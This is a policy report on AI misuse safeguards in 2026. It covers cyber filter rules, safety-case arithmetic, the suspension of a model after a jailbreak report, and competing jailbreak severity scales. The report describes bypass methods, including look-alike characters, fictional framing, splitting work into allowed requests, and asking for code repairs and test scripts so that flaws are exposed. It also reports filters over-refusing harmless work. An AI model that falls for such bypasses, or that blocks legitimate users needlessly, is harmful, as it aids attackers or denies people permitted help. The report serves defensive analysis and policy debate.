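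Two weeks after the release, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which shows how much now depends on the safeguards. The test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose designers had reviewed its security and left no deliberate way in. With its cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts. This indicates what a customer with a complete jailbreak could do, not what an ordinary customer can do. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency told organisations to reassess their defences.

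Anthropic restricted access to its strongest models instead of delaying them. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the underlying model equals or exceeds Mythos 5 in the company's cyber tests. Anthropic built the new filters to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as before, except that Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, as Anthropic already allowed with Opus 5. The evidence for that release included the outside testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak in 74 hours.

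Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair on 9 November. As before, anyone can use Fable, and organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic made both decisions itself. Splitting the product makes each decision easier, because the company does not need one set of rules to suit both a hospital's security team and an anonymous stranger.

Google's process can end at the second step. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the subjects the company tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, reached an alert threshold for cyber capabilities, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies. Google set that threshold as an early warning, and judged that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level, which would have required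 stronger safeguards. The company kept its existing safeguards.

Gemini 4 has since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the older model shows how important the capability judgement is. FAR.AI's red-teamer later found 231 universal jailbreaks for it in requests about weapons and cyberattacks. These jailbreaks give an attacker limited uplift if Google judged the model's abilities correctly, but the weak safeguards are a serious problem if Google underestimated those abilities.

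### How findings become filter rules

A company that decides to release a model behind filters must then specify what the filters should block. In July 2026, Anthropic published unusually detailed rules for Fable 5, which divide cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing or debugging malware, ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block all of it |
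| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, bypassing logins, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, teaching | Allow it, since any block is probably a mistake |

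Anthropic sorts requests partly by who gains more from the answer. Improving ransomware helps attackers far more than defenders, so the company prohibits it for everyone. The balance is less clear for some other requests, such as evading antivirus software. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise this, but bans it anyway because it is so common in real attacks. The company also prohibits improving malware but treats analysing it as benign, even though both tasks may begin with the same file.

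High-risk dual use includes the daily work of many security professionals. A penetration tester and an attacker may both ask for a way past a library's login page, but only the tester has the library's permission. A filter cannot check for permission, so Anthropic relies on its verification programmes to restore access for some users.

Anthropic divides the search for software flaws between two of its categories according to uplift. Finding a flaw is low-risk if other widely available models can find it too, and high-risk if only Fable 5 can. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually gain more than attackers when someone finds and reports a flaw, but a tool nobody else has could give attackers a head start. It blocks the automatic building of exploits in either case.

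This makes the rule depend on what other companies release. When a competitor's model becomes able to find a type of flaw, requests to find such flaws move from high-risk to low-risk, even though their wording has not changed. The boundary is also hard for a filter to apply, because nobody knows how obscure a flaw is until the model has found it. Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 search source code may partly reflect both problems.

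Findings from red teams, customers and investigators lead to changes in filter rules. A jailbreak report preceded the government's June 2026 order against Fable 5. After that report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers only one technique, so it gives little indication of how the filter will handle the next one.

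A finding can also show that a rule was too broad, as happened with Anthropic's first biology filter for Fable 5. OpenAI's restrictions are similar to Anthropic's. For users outside its access programme, OpenAI blocks large-scale automated searches for flaws and the development of multi-stage exploits. In biology, it restricts some help with laboratory work, even when legitimate scientists might ask for it.

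These rules apply only to particular subjects. For example, Anthropic's cyber filters don't cover fraud, cheating in video games or programs that solve CAPTCHAs. Other filters cover some of these activities, and Anthropic doesn't consider all of them harmful.

### The safety margin and who pays for it

Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. As a result, the filters block requests that they cannot clearly classify as safe, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

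Under Anthropic's definition, an attacker can get the same help with a low-risk request from another model, so blocking the request achieves little directly. The benefit comes from catching high-risk requests that look low-risk. Someone who wants an exploit may describe the job as a routine scan, and a wide margin is more likely to catch that request.

Mistaken blocks mostly harm the people who are blocked, including network administrators, students and programmers checking their own code, while the public at large benefits when an attack is prevented. Anthropic admitted at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards were still stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. Frustrated customers may leave, which gives the company a commercial reason to loosen the safeguards, and the possible victims of an attack are not among the customers who complain.

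Complaints about over-blocking can come from the rule itself or from the filter's mistakes. A filter that blocks a penetration tester has applied the rule correctly, so a more accurate filter would not help, and the tester needs verified access or a different rule. Blocking an administrator who asks how to install a patch is a mistake that better training data could fix. A developer that counts all complaints together can't tell which remedy it needs.

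In SecureBio's tests with safeguards on, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI's own tests of the model without filters show a similar trade-off. Unsafe answers to the most severe biology requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

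The new safeguards wrongly refused about 37 more of every 1,000 people who asked a harmless biology question. If one of those people is a doctor in a hurry, the harm could go beyond inconvenience, though falling back to a weaker model would reduce it.

### Arguing from red-team hours to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument that the risk remaining after all these steps is acceptable, with evidence that other people can examine. A company can follow the steps without making that argument. According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind's framework requires one for a model that reaches a critical level, and a corporate governance body has to approve the safety case before general release.

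*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the case of an imaginary developer. The developer first pays red-teamers to obtain forbidden help under realistic conditions, including the risk of losing their accounts, and records how much effort they need. It then uses this measurement in a model of how many real attackers would give up. Finally, it compares the expected harm with a limit it set beforehand, and repeats the calculation when new jailbreaks appear.

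A much simpler version of the calculation shows how the argument works. The expected extra harm in a year is

H = N × s × (q₁ − q₀) × D,

where N is the number of people who attempt an attack, s is the share who get past the safeguards, q₁ is their chance of success with the model's full help, q₀ is their chance without it, and D is the damage from one success. The difference q₁ − q₀ is the uplift.

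Suppose that 200 people a year make an attempt, that the model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and that one success does $1 billion of damage. These numbers are invented. Without safeguards, the expected extra harm is 200 × 0.004 × $1 billion, or $800 million a year.

To find s, the developer needs to know how long attackers will keep trying. Suppose they try for 10 hours on average, and the share still trying after h hours is e^(−h/10). If red-teamers need 30 hours to find a jailbreak, about 5% of attackers will keep trying that long, and the extra harm falls to $40 million. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

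| Situation | Share who get the model's help | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100% | $800 million |
| A jailbreak takes 30 hours, as the red team found | 5% | $40 million |
| Real attackers need only 10 hours | 37% | $294 million |
| Someone posts a jailbreak that half the attackers can use, and the company fixes it in a week | 50% for one week, then 5% | $47 million |
| The same jailbreak works all year | 50% | $400 million |

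The third row shows the effect of the weakest assumption, that red-teamers need about as long as real attackers. A threefold error in the hours increases the harm more than sevenfold. Errors that large are easy to make because luck has so much effect on a single red-team time. Real attackers may also have better tools than the testers, or more patience than the developer assumed.

The argument also depends on attackers working separately. Once someone shares a jailbreak, others can use it without spending hours finding it themselves, and the harm depends on how quickly the company notices. A fast response keeps the damage in the fourth row close to the original estimate, but a jailbreak shared privately could work for much longer than a week.

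Nobody has good data on how many people attempt such attacks or how often they succeed, especially with biological weapons, so developers have to ask experts for estimates. The expected harm is proportional to both numbers. If there are ten times as many attackers as the experts thought, the expected harm is ten times as large.

OpenAI also relies on the argument, made for GPT-5.6, that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so safeguards can still stop an attacker who completes one of them. This is plausible for a biological weapon, where a novice would need help repeatedly. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because an expert could do great damage with a single working exploit for widely used software. An attacker can also divide the work into requests that the rules allow, as the testers of Fable 5.1 did, and the time needed to find a universal jailbreak doesn't measure how hard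 that is.

These weaknesses are a reason to treat the final number with caution, but executives who decide by judgement alone rely on the same assumptions. Writing them down lets a critic dispute the 30 hours or the 200 attackers directly. The company can also see which facts to watch after release, such as how long new jailbreaks keep working.

### What outside bodies require

In all the cases above, the company that built the model decided whether to release it. A few outside bodies now set conditions or test models themselves, but only some of their requirements are legally binding.

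| Arrangement | What it asks of developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, including by attacking them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Binding for models offered in the EU |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Follow detailed steps that show compliance with the Act | Voluntary to sign |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report on new models and disclose critical safety incidents | Binding for large developers |
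| Testing by CAISI and AISI | Give government testers access, often before release | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Voluntary |

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses this risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these duties up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

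The Act gives little detail on how strong a filter should be. The Code, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign it agree to make their safeguards robust against jailbreaks, to send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements and show another way that it does.

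SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some legal force to frameworks that companies wrote for themselves. A large developer may choose its own rules, but it breaks the law if it makes materially false statements about following them. The developer could still avoid a difficult requirement by openly changing its framework.

In 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI has done more of the published work on jailbreaks. Neither body can stop a release under its testing agreements. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 although AISI had been unable to check the final safeguards, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 while AISI was still improving its attack.

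Companies still have reasons to cooperate. They get skilled testing, and a clean result from a government institute is more convincing than one of their own. But a company that controls access to its model can also limit how long testers have. The US government can go further by issuing an order, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026, though it was responding to a particular report and not a regular test.

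The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so companies may hire their first auditors before anyone has settled what they should check.

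## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreak severity

In June 2026, a report of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale. The order took the model offline for nearly three weeks, while officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. They had no shared method for rating severity, so Anthropic and several other companies began drafting one.

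### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. In its announcement, Anthropic called Fable 5 more capable than any model it had made generally available.

The first public claim of a jailbreak came a day later. According to the security company Arms Cyber, a red-teamer known as Pliny the Liberator announced on 10 June that his team had got past Fable 5's filters. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, reports that he claimed to have used unusual characters, look-alike letters and fictional stories, among other methods. These are familiar forms of disguise and role-play.

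Two days later, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic did not name Pliny but denied that any tester had found a universal jailbreak. It described the jailbreaks reported to it as harmless or minor and said none gave help that only a Mythos model could provide. Pliny's claim and Anthropic's denial can both be true, since a person can get past a filter without finding a method that works on many tasks. Anthropic's description is harder to reconcile with AISI's test before the release, in which a jailbreak got Fable 5 to complete several malicious steps, though Anthropic may have meant only the reports it had received since the launch.

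Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in cyber defence, had meanwhile written a paper about another way around the safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, it closed both models to everyone but kept its other models available.

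CNAS describes this as the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model. In its client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they now need to check their users' nationality.

Mythos 5 came back first, after the government approved its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic still had to coordinate with the government before more of its Mythos partners, including foreign ones, could regain access.

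### What the Amazon researchers did

Anthropic showed the Amazon paper privately to Katie Moussouris, who created some of the first programmes that pay people to report software flaws. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Moussouris described the experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, an article from Luta Security, the company she runs.

The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they asked the models to fix the code instead, they got usable answers. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

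A request for a repair can reveal a flaw because the model has to find the flaw before it can fix it. Suppose the programmer at the public library asks for a corrected version of the login page. Anyone who compares the two versions can see which lines were unsafe. A script that tests the repair reveals even more, because it has to trigger the flaw in the old version but not in the new one. The library can use the script to confirm that the repair works, and an attacker can use it against another library that hasn't installed the repair.

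This may explain why people described the same experiment so differently. Moussouris describes scripts for testing patches, while Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. They were probably describing the same kind of output.

Whether the method was a jailbreak depends on what Anthropic meant Fable 5 to refuse. Moussouris argues that it was not, because defenders need to find flaws, fix them and test the repairs every day. Anthropic called it a borderline case, in which the researchers had reached only the safety margin. That explanation fits the simple flaws better than the exploit code, since exploit development is high-risk under Anthropic's own filter rules.

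### The case for the order and the case against it

The order gave Anthropic no details of the government's concern, so outsiders know the reasons mainly from reports. According to CNAS, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had used jailbreaks to extract information useful for cyberattacks. The administration called its source a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS adds that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and take the model down.

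Anthropic's account makes the delay look more reasonable. On 12 June, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. But the company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Neither account gives the date when Anthropic first saw the technique, so the charge of slowness is hard to judge.

Acting before the facts are clear is defensible. An official who considers a missed jailbreak 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary shutdown should act when the chance of a jailbreak is about 1%, by the same rule that sets a filter's threshold. A warning from a trusted company about a model with Mythos's abilities could easily justify that much suspicion, particularly as AISI was still improving its own attack when Anthropic released the model.

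This argument supports a short pause better than an 18-day restriction. Testers could have given the same code to other models within days, and the result would have raised or lowered the 1% figure. The order also fit the problem poorly. It restricted only foreigners by its terms, though an American criminal with a serious jailbreak would be just as dangerous. It also closed access to Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had already selected as trusted defenders.

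Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave no uplift. It tested less capable models on the flaws in the Amazon paper and found that many, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify those flaws. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had said on the first evening that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

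These results are strong evidence about the outputs in the paper, although they come from the company whose product was at stake. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers used known and planted flaws. This made answers easy to check but didn't test whether the same request would lead Fable 5 to find a new flaw that no other model could. Someone who asked Fable 5 to repair a large program with an undiscovered weakness might have got more help than Haiku could offer. To rule that out, testers would have to try the technique on much harder code.

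Anthropic also objected to the standard that the order seemed to set. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no leading developer could release anything. Resilient Cyber supports part of this argument by citing Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, who proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. A rule against any jailbreak would therefore ban every model. The government had not announced such a rule or any other, so companies could not tell what would lead to the next recall.

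Moussouris thought the order would weaken defenders without stopping attackers. She believed that a developer could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing code, and that foreign and open-weight models beyond the reach of US controls would match Fable 5 within months. She compared the order to a 2013 change to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. The new rules on "intrusion software" were so broad that they accidentally covered people reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Moussouris later helped negotiate exemptions.

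She has relevant experience, including a seat on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but she was not neutral. Anthropic had chosen to show her the paper, and she signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Some people who had not read the paper also doubted the case. In *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a commentary published after the models returned, mtslive was unconvinced by the concerns about Fable 5 and thought the Amazon example showed too little familiarity with what AI models could already do.

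On the public evidence, the critics have the better case about this finding, because nobody has shown that it gave an attacker anything new. The government may have had other evidence, since CNAS mentions several companies and Anthropic knew of only one report. Even if it did, officials could have told Anthropic what had to change before the models could return.

### What changed before the model returned

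Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The result partly contradicts Moussouris, who had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. But the fix had the drawback she predicted. Anthropic says the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the library's programmer is now more likely to trigger it when she asks the model to repair her own login page.

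Blocked requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration, so an attacker who wants only what the Amazon researchers obtained may still get it. The new filter is useful mainly if someone tries the technique on harder code, where Fable 5 might find something that Opus 4.8 would miss.

Anthropic also made commitments to the government. It promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas important to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with officials on those models. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and share its threat reports before publication. It also promised computing power for government testing and research.

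These commitments could help prevent a repeat, because officials who have already tested a model's filters can judge a new report faster. But they are voluntary and do not settle what kind of jailbreak justifies a shutdown. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and the rules apply equally to all leading developers.

### The draft severity scale

Just after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as dangerous as the one below it, so the difference between levels 3 and 4 is much larger than that between levels 1 and 2.

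The person rating a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is the jailbreak's uplift. A score of 4, the maximum, means that the jailbreak produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if many of the answers are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
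- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. One that is already public gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, can score 0.

Anthropic separates expertise in hacking from expertise in using language models. A jailbreak rates low on capability gain if it helps only beginner hackers, and low on ease of weaponization if it works only for people who are very good at prompting. How hard a jailbreak is to perform therefore doesn't determine how valuable it is to an expert hacker.

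The rater adds the four scores and looks up the total to find the level. Adding may seem odd, since these factors multiply in a calculation of expected harm. But adding is the right operation if the scores behave like logarithms, because

log(a × b × c × d) = log a + log b + log c + log d.

Anthropic describes the jailbreak severity scale as "logarithmic in spirit", but has not assigned an exact multiplier to each point. If each point tripled the danger, a jailbreak that scored four points higher would be 81 times (3^4) as dangerous.

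A logarithmic score cannot represent zero, but a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do adds no danger, however easy it is to use. CJS therefore has a separate rule for this case. When capability gain is 0, the rater records CJS-0 without considering the other three scores.

The total is a minimum, so a rater can raise the final level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output may be dangerous enough by itself, the weakness may take a long time to fix, or the jailbreak may become much worse when combined with others.

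Mitchell reports two of the examples Anthropic published with the draft. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces a database attack found in ordinary tutorials is rated CJS-0.

### Log4Shell at two dates

Log4Shell, a 2021 software flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's computers, shows how the rules work together. Suppose that a difficult, secret technique gets a model to find this flaw and no others. The next table gives illustrative scores, with all four axes assumed to run from 0 to 4.

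| | December 2021 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, since no other tool can find the flaw | 0, since every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | 0 | Not counted |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | Not counted |
| Discoverability | 0 | Not counted |
| Total | 5 out of 16 | Scoring stops |
| Final level | The level for 5 points, or higher at the rater's discretion | CJS-0 |

A score of five out of 16 seems far too low for a previously unknown flaw in software used all over the world. The score is low because the technique is narrow, difficult and secret, but using it once would be enough to cause a disaster. A rater could raise the level for that reason, since Anthropic specifically mentions new critical flaws in widely used software.

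The drop to zero in 2026 would not happen on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0-to-10 scale for software flaws. *Log4shell*, a paper on detecting and fixing the flaw of that name, notes that it received a 10. That score describes the danger to a computer that still has the flaw, so it does not fall when scanners become able to detect it. CJS describes what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, and that advantage can disappear while the flaw itself remains dangerous.

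### Rating the Amazon finding

The next table applies the four axes to the Amazon finding, again assuming that each runs from 0 to 4. The scores are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic, Amazon or the government. Those in the first column are based on Anthropic's tests alone. Those in the second also take into account some chance that the technique would have found harder flaws in other code.

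| | No uplift | A little uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models produced the same results | 1: Fable 5 might do better than they would on harder code |
| Breadth | Not counted | 2: it worked on several flaws, but all in the same kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Not counted | 2: the request was simple, but the scripts took several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Not counted | 4: any programmer might make the same request by accident |
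| Total | Scoring stops | 9 out of 16 |

The evidence fits the first column better because it concerns what the technique actually did. That would make the finding CJS-0. However, one more point for capability gain would raise the total from zero to more than half the maximum.

The scale alone would therefore not have settled the dispute in June, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about capability gain, the one score that can cancel all the others. To agree on a rating, they would first have had to agree on which models to compare with Fable 5 and how hard the test code should be. The scale would still have helped by focusing the dispute on questions such as whether Haiku can reproduce a result, which is easier to resolve than whether a jailbreak is "narrow".

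### The CNAS proposal

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also has four axes, which overlap with Anthropic's:

| What the rater considers | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Whether it works on long tasks | No separate axis | Depth |
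| How much skill it takes | Ease of weaponization | Part of diffusion |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

CNAS's main addition is depth, which separates jailbreaks that work for one exchange, those that last through a conversation, and those that keep a model working through a long task with software tools. This matters for cases like AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5, which worked on single questions but not reliably on whole attacks. Raters using Anthropic's draft could account for depth under breadth or ease of weaponization, but two raters might do so differently.

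CNAS's universality is broader than Anthropic's breadth because it includes jailbreaks that work across unrelated subjects. A jailbreak that helps with both hacking and biological weapons would rate higher on universality than one that helps only with hacking. CJS covers only cyber jailbreaks. But CNAS gives no numbers and no rule for combining its axes, so it is less useful for rating a jailbreak that is high on one axis and low on another.

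The larger difference is who does the rating. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process in which they receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and variations of it, try it on other companies' models, and decide how severe it is. In the Amazon case, officials could have learned from their own testers whether variations of the technique worked on harder code and whether tests on other models showed that it gave any uplift.

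CNAS also proposes that the government match its response to the jailbreak's severity. The mildest response is to fix the specific jailbreak. Stronger ones include correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users who have verified their identity, and taking the model offline. The government could also protect likely targets, for example by helping power companies repair their systems. If such a list had existed in June, officials would have had to explain why the weaker measures were not enough.

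### What software security learned from CVSS

Software companies have used CVSS for nearly two decades, and their experience suggests that a severity score is easy to misuse. Resilient Cyber explains that many organisations fixed the flaws with the highest scores first. But a flaw can score 9 even if no criminal has ever used it, or if it is on a machine that nobody outside the company can reach. The article cites research showing that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random.

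The US government has since moved its agencies from CVSS-based deadlines to a decision process that takes other facts into account. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that prioritise with EPSS can reduce their risk as much as those that use CVSS, with an eighth of the repair work.

Unlike CVSS, CJS compares a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have, but none of its axes records whether anyone is using the jailbreak. Anthropic does consider this in describing its own response, promising to begin immediate countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

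The rating also doesn't account for where the model is running. A jailbreak that might produce a few embarrassing replies from the bakery's chatbot could shut down a company's servers if used on a model that controls them. Only that company knows what the model can reach, so it would have to adjust the rating itself. Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't do this, because most never adjusted their CVSS scores either.

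0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an earlier scale from a bounty programme for AI flaws, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The number of companies and models affected accounts for 40% of the score, and the technique's flexibility across subjects and the danger of its outputs account for the other 60%. A weakness that affects every company's model scores higher, which makes sense for a programme deciding whom to warn. But the formula has no separate term for what an attacker could do without the jailbreak. That baseline changes over time, and it was the central issue in the Fable 5 dispute.

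### Who sets the score

The most obvious objection to CJS is that a developer would be rating the failures of its own product. A low rating saves it the cost of a fix and may help it avoid regulatory action. The rule that raters can only raise the level gives little protection, because the developer also calculates the minimum and can score capability gain at 0, which leaves no other scores to add.

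People who report jailbreaks already complain about this. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the large developers. He says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the companies listen to his team but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act. An unknown researcher without his contacts can probably expect worse.

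Anthropic named all eight models in its comparison, but an outside group repeating the test would also need the code and prompts from the Amazon paper. An independent laboratory could receive them in confidence and publish only the result, which would keep the technique private and still give the public a reason to trust the score.

Resilient Cyber proposes giving the scale to an outside body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guides. OWASP was already developing AIVSS, a scoring system for many kinds of AI flaw, which had reached version 0.8. The article's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. Other members come from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency, so the companies would still have a say in the scale but would not own it.

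### When the baseline moves

The second objection is that, because the score depends on a comparison with existing tools, a falling score can give a false impression of safety. The comparison does make sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since a company gains little by blocking an answer that anyone can get elsewhere.

The invented attackers in the earlier safety-case example have a 0.1% chance of success without a model's help and a 0.5% chance with it, so a jailbreak of that model gives them an uplift of 0.4 percentage points. If a competitor then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, every attacker has a 0.5% chance without the jailbreak. The jailbreak now adds nothing, and its rating drops to CJS-0, even though the public faces five times as much danger from each attacker as it did before either model existed.

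The developer with the weakest safeguards can therefore lower everyone else's ratings. Each company could truthfully claim that its jailbreaks add nothing, because another company's model is just as helpful. This would reward the industry for the spread of the abilities it is trying to control. A regulator would need to know how dangerous the jailbroken model is in absolute terms, as well as how much it adds.

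The rating also depends on what counts as an existing tool. GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, and AISI had found a universal jailbreak for them in six hours. If raters counted everything a jailbroken GPT-5.5 could do, a failure in one company's safeguards would make a jailbreak of another company's model seem less severe. Anthropic avoided this problem in the Amazon case by pointing out that other models found the flaws without a bypass, but its draft leaves harder cases open to dispute. A rating would be easier to check if it included a date and a list of the tools compared.

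### Later proposals

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, had proposed a scale modelled on CVSS. The scale grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's, which suggests that the proposal grew out of the July draft, though it could be a separate effort.

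The forum's involvement would help several companies use the same terms, but it would not resolve the objection about self-scoring, since the forum's members build the models. The same objection applies to a larger plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to set up their own AI safety standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

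## What happens to the rules when bypasses are shared in public

A jailbreak usually becomes more dangerous when someone posts it online. But the developer also learns what to fix, other companies can test their own models, and customers get independent evidence about the safeguards. Whether publication does more good than harm depends on how much the finder reveals and whether anyone can fix the weakness.

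### How a shared jailbreak erodes a rule

Suppose one of the bakery's customers spends 30 hours finding a wording that makes the chatbot reveal its recipes. If he posts it, anyone else can find it and paste it in within five minutes. When n people use it, the average effort per person is

30 hours ÷ n + 5 minutes.

That is 23 minutes for 100 people and about 7 minutes for 1,000. The bakery still forbids the chatbot from giving out recipes, but the rule now stops only people who haven't seen the post.

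People who copy a jailbreak also benefit from skills they don't have. After Pliny the Liberator's claim in June 2026, the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the model's restriction had not lasted a week. A reader replied under the post that this meant little, because Pliny seemed to have needed all his tricks and experience that nobody else had. That is a fair point about finding such a jailbreak, and about using one that an expert has to adjust at every step, but it doesn't apply to a finished prompt that works when a beginner pastes it in.

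CNAS makes a similar distinction in its proposed rating system. Its "diffusion" axis runs from methods known to one sophisticated team, to methods shared among groups of moderate ability, to methods published openly. It also separates publishing a technique from publishing a prompt, since readers still have to do some work to use a technique.

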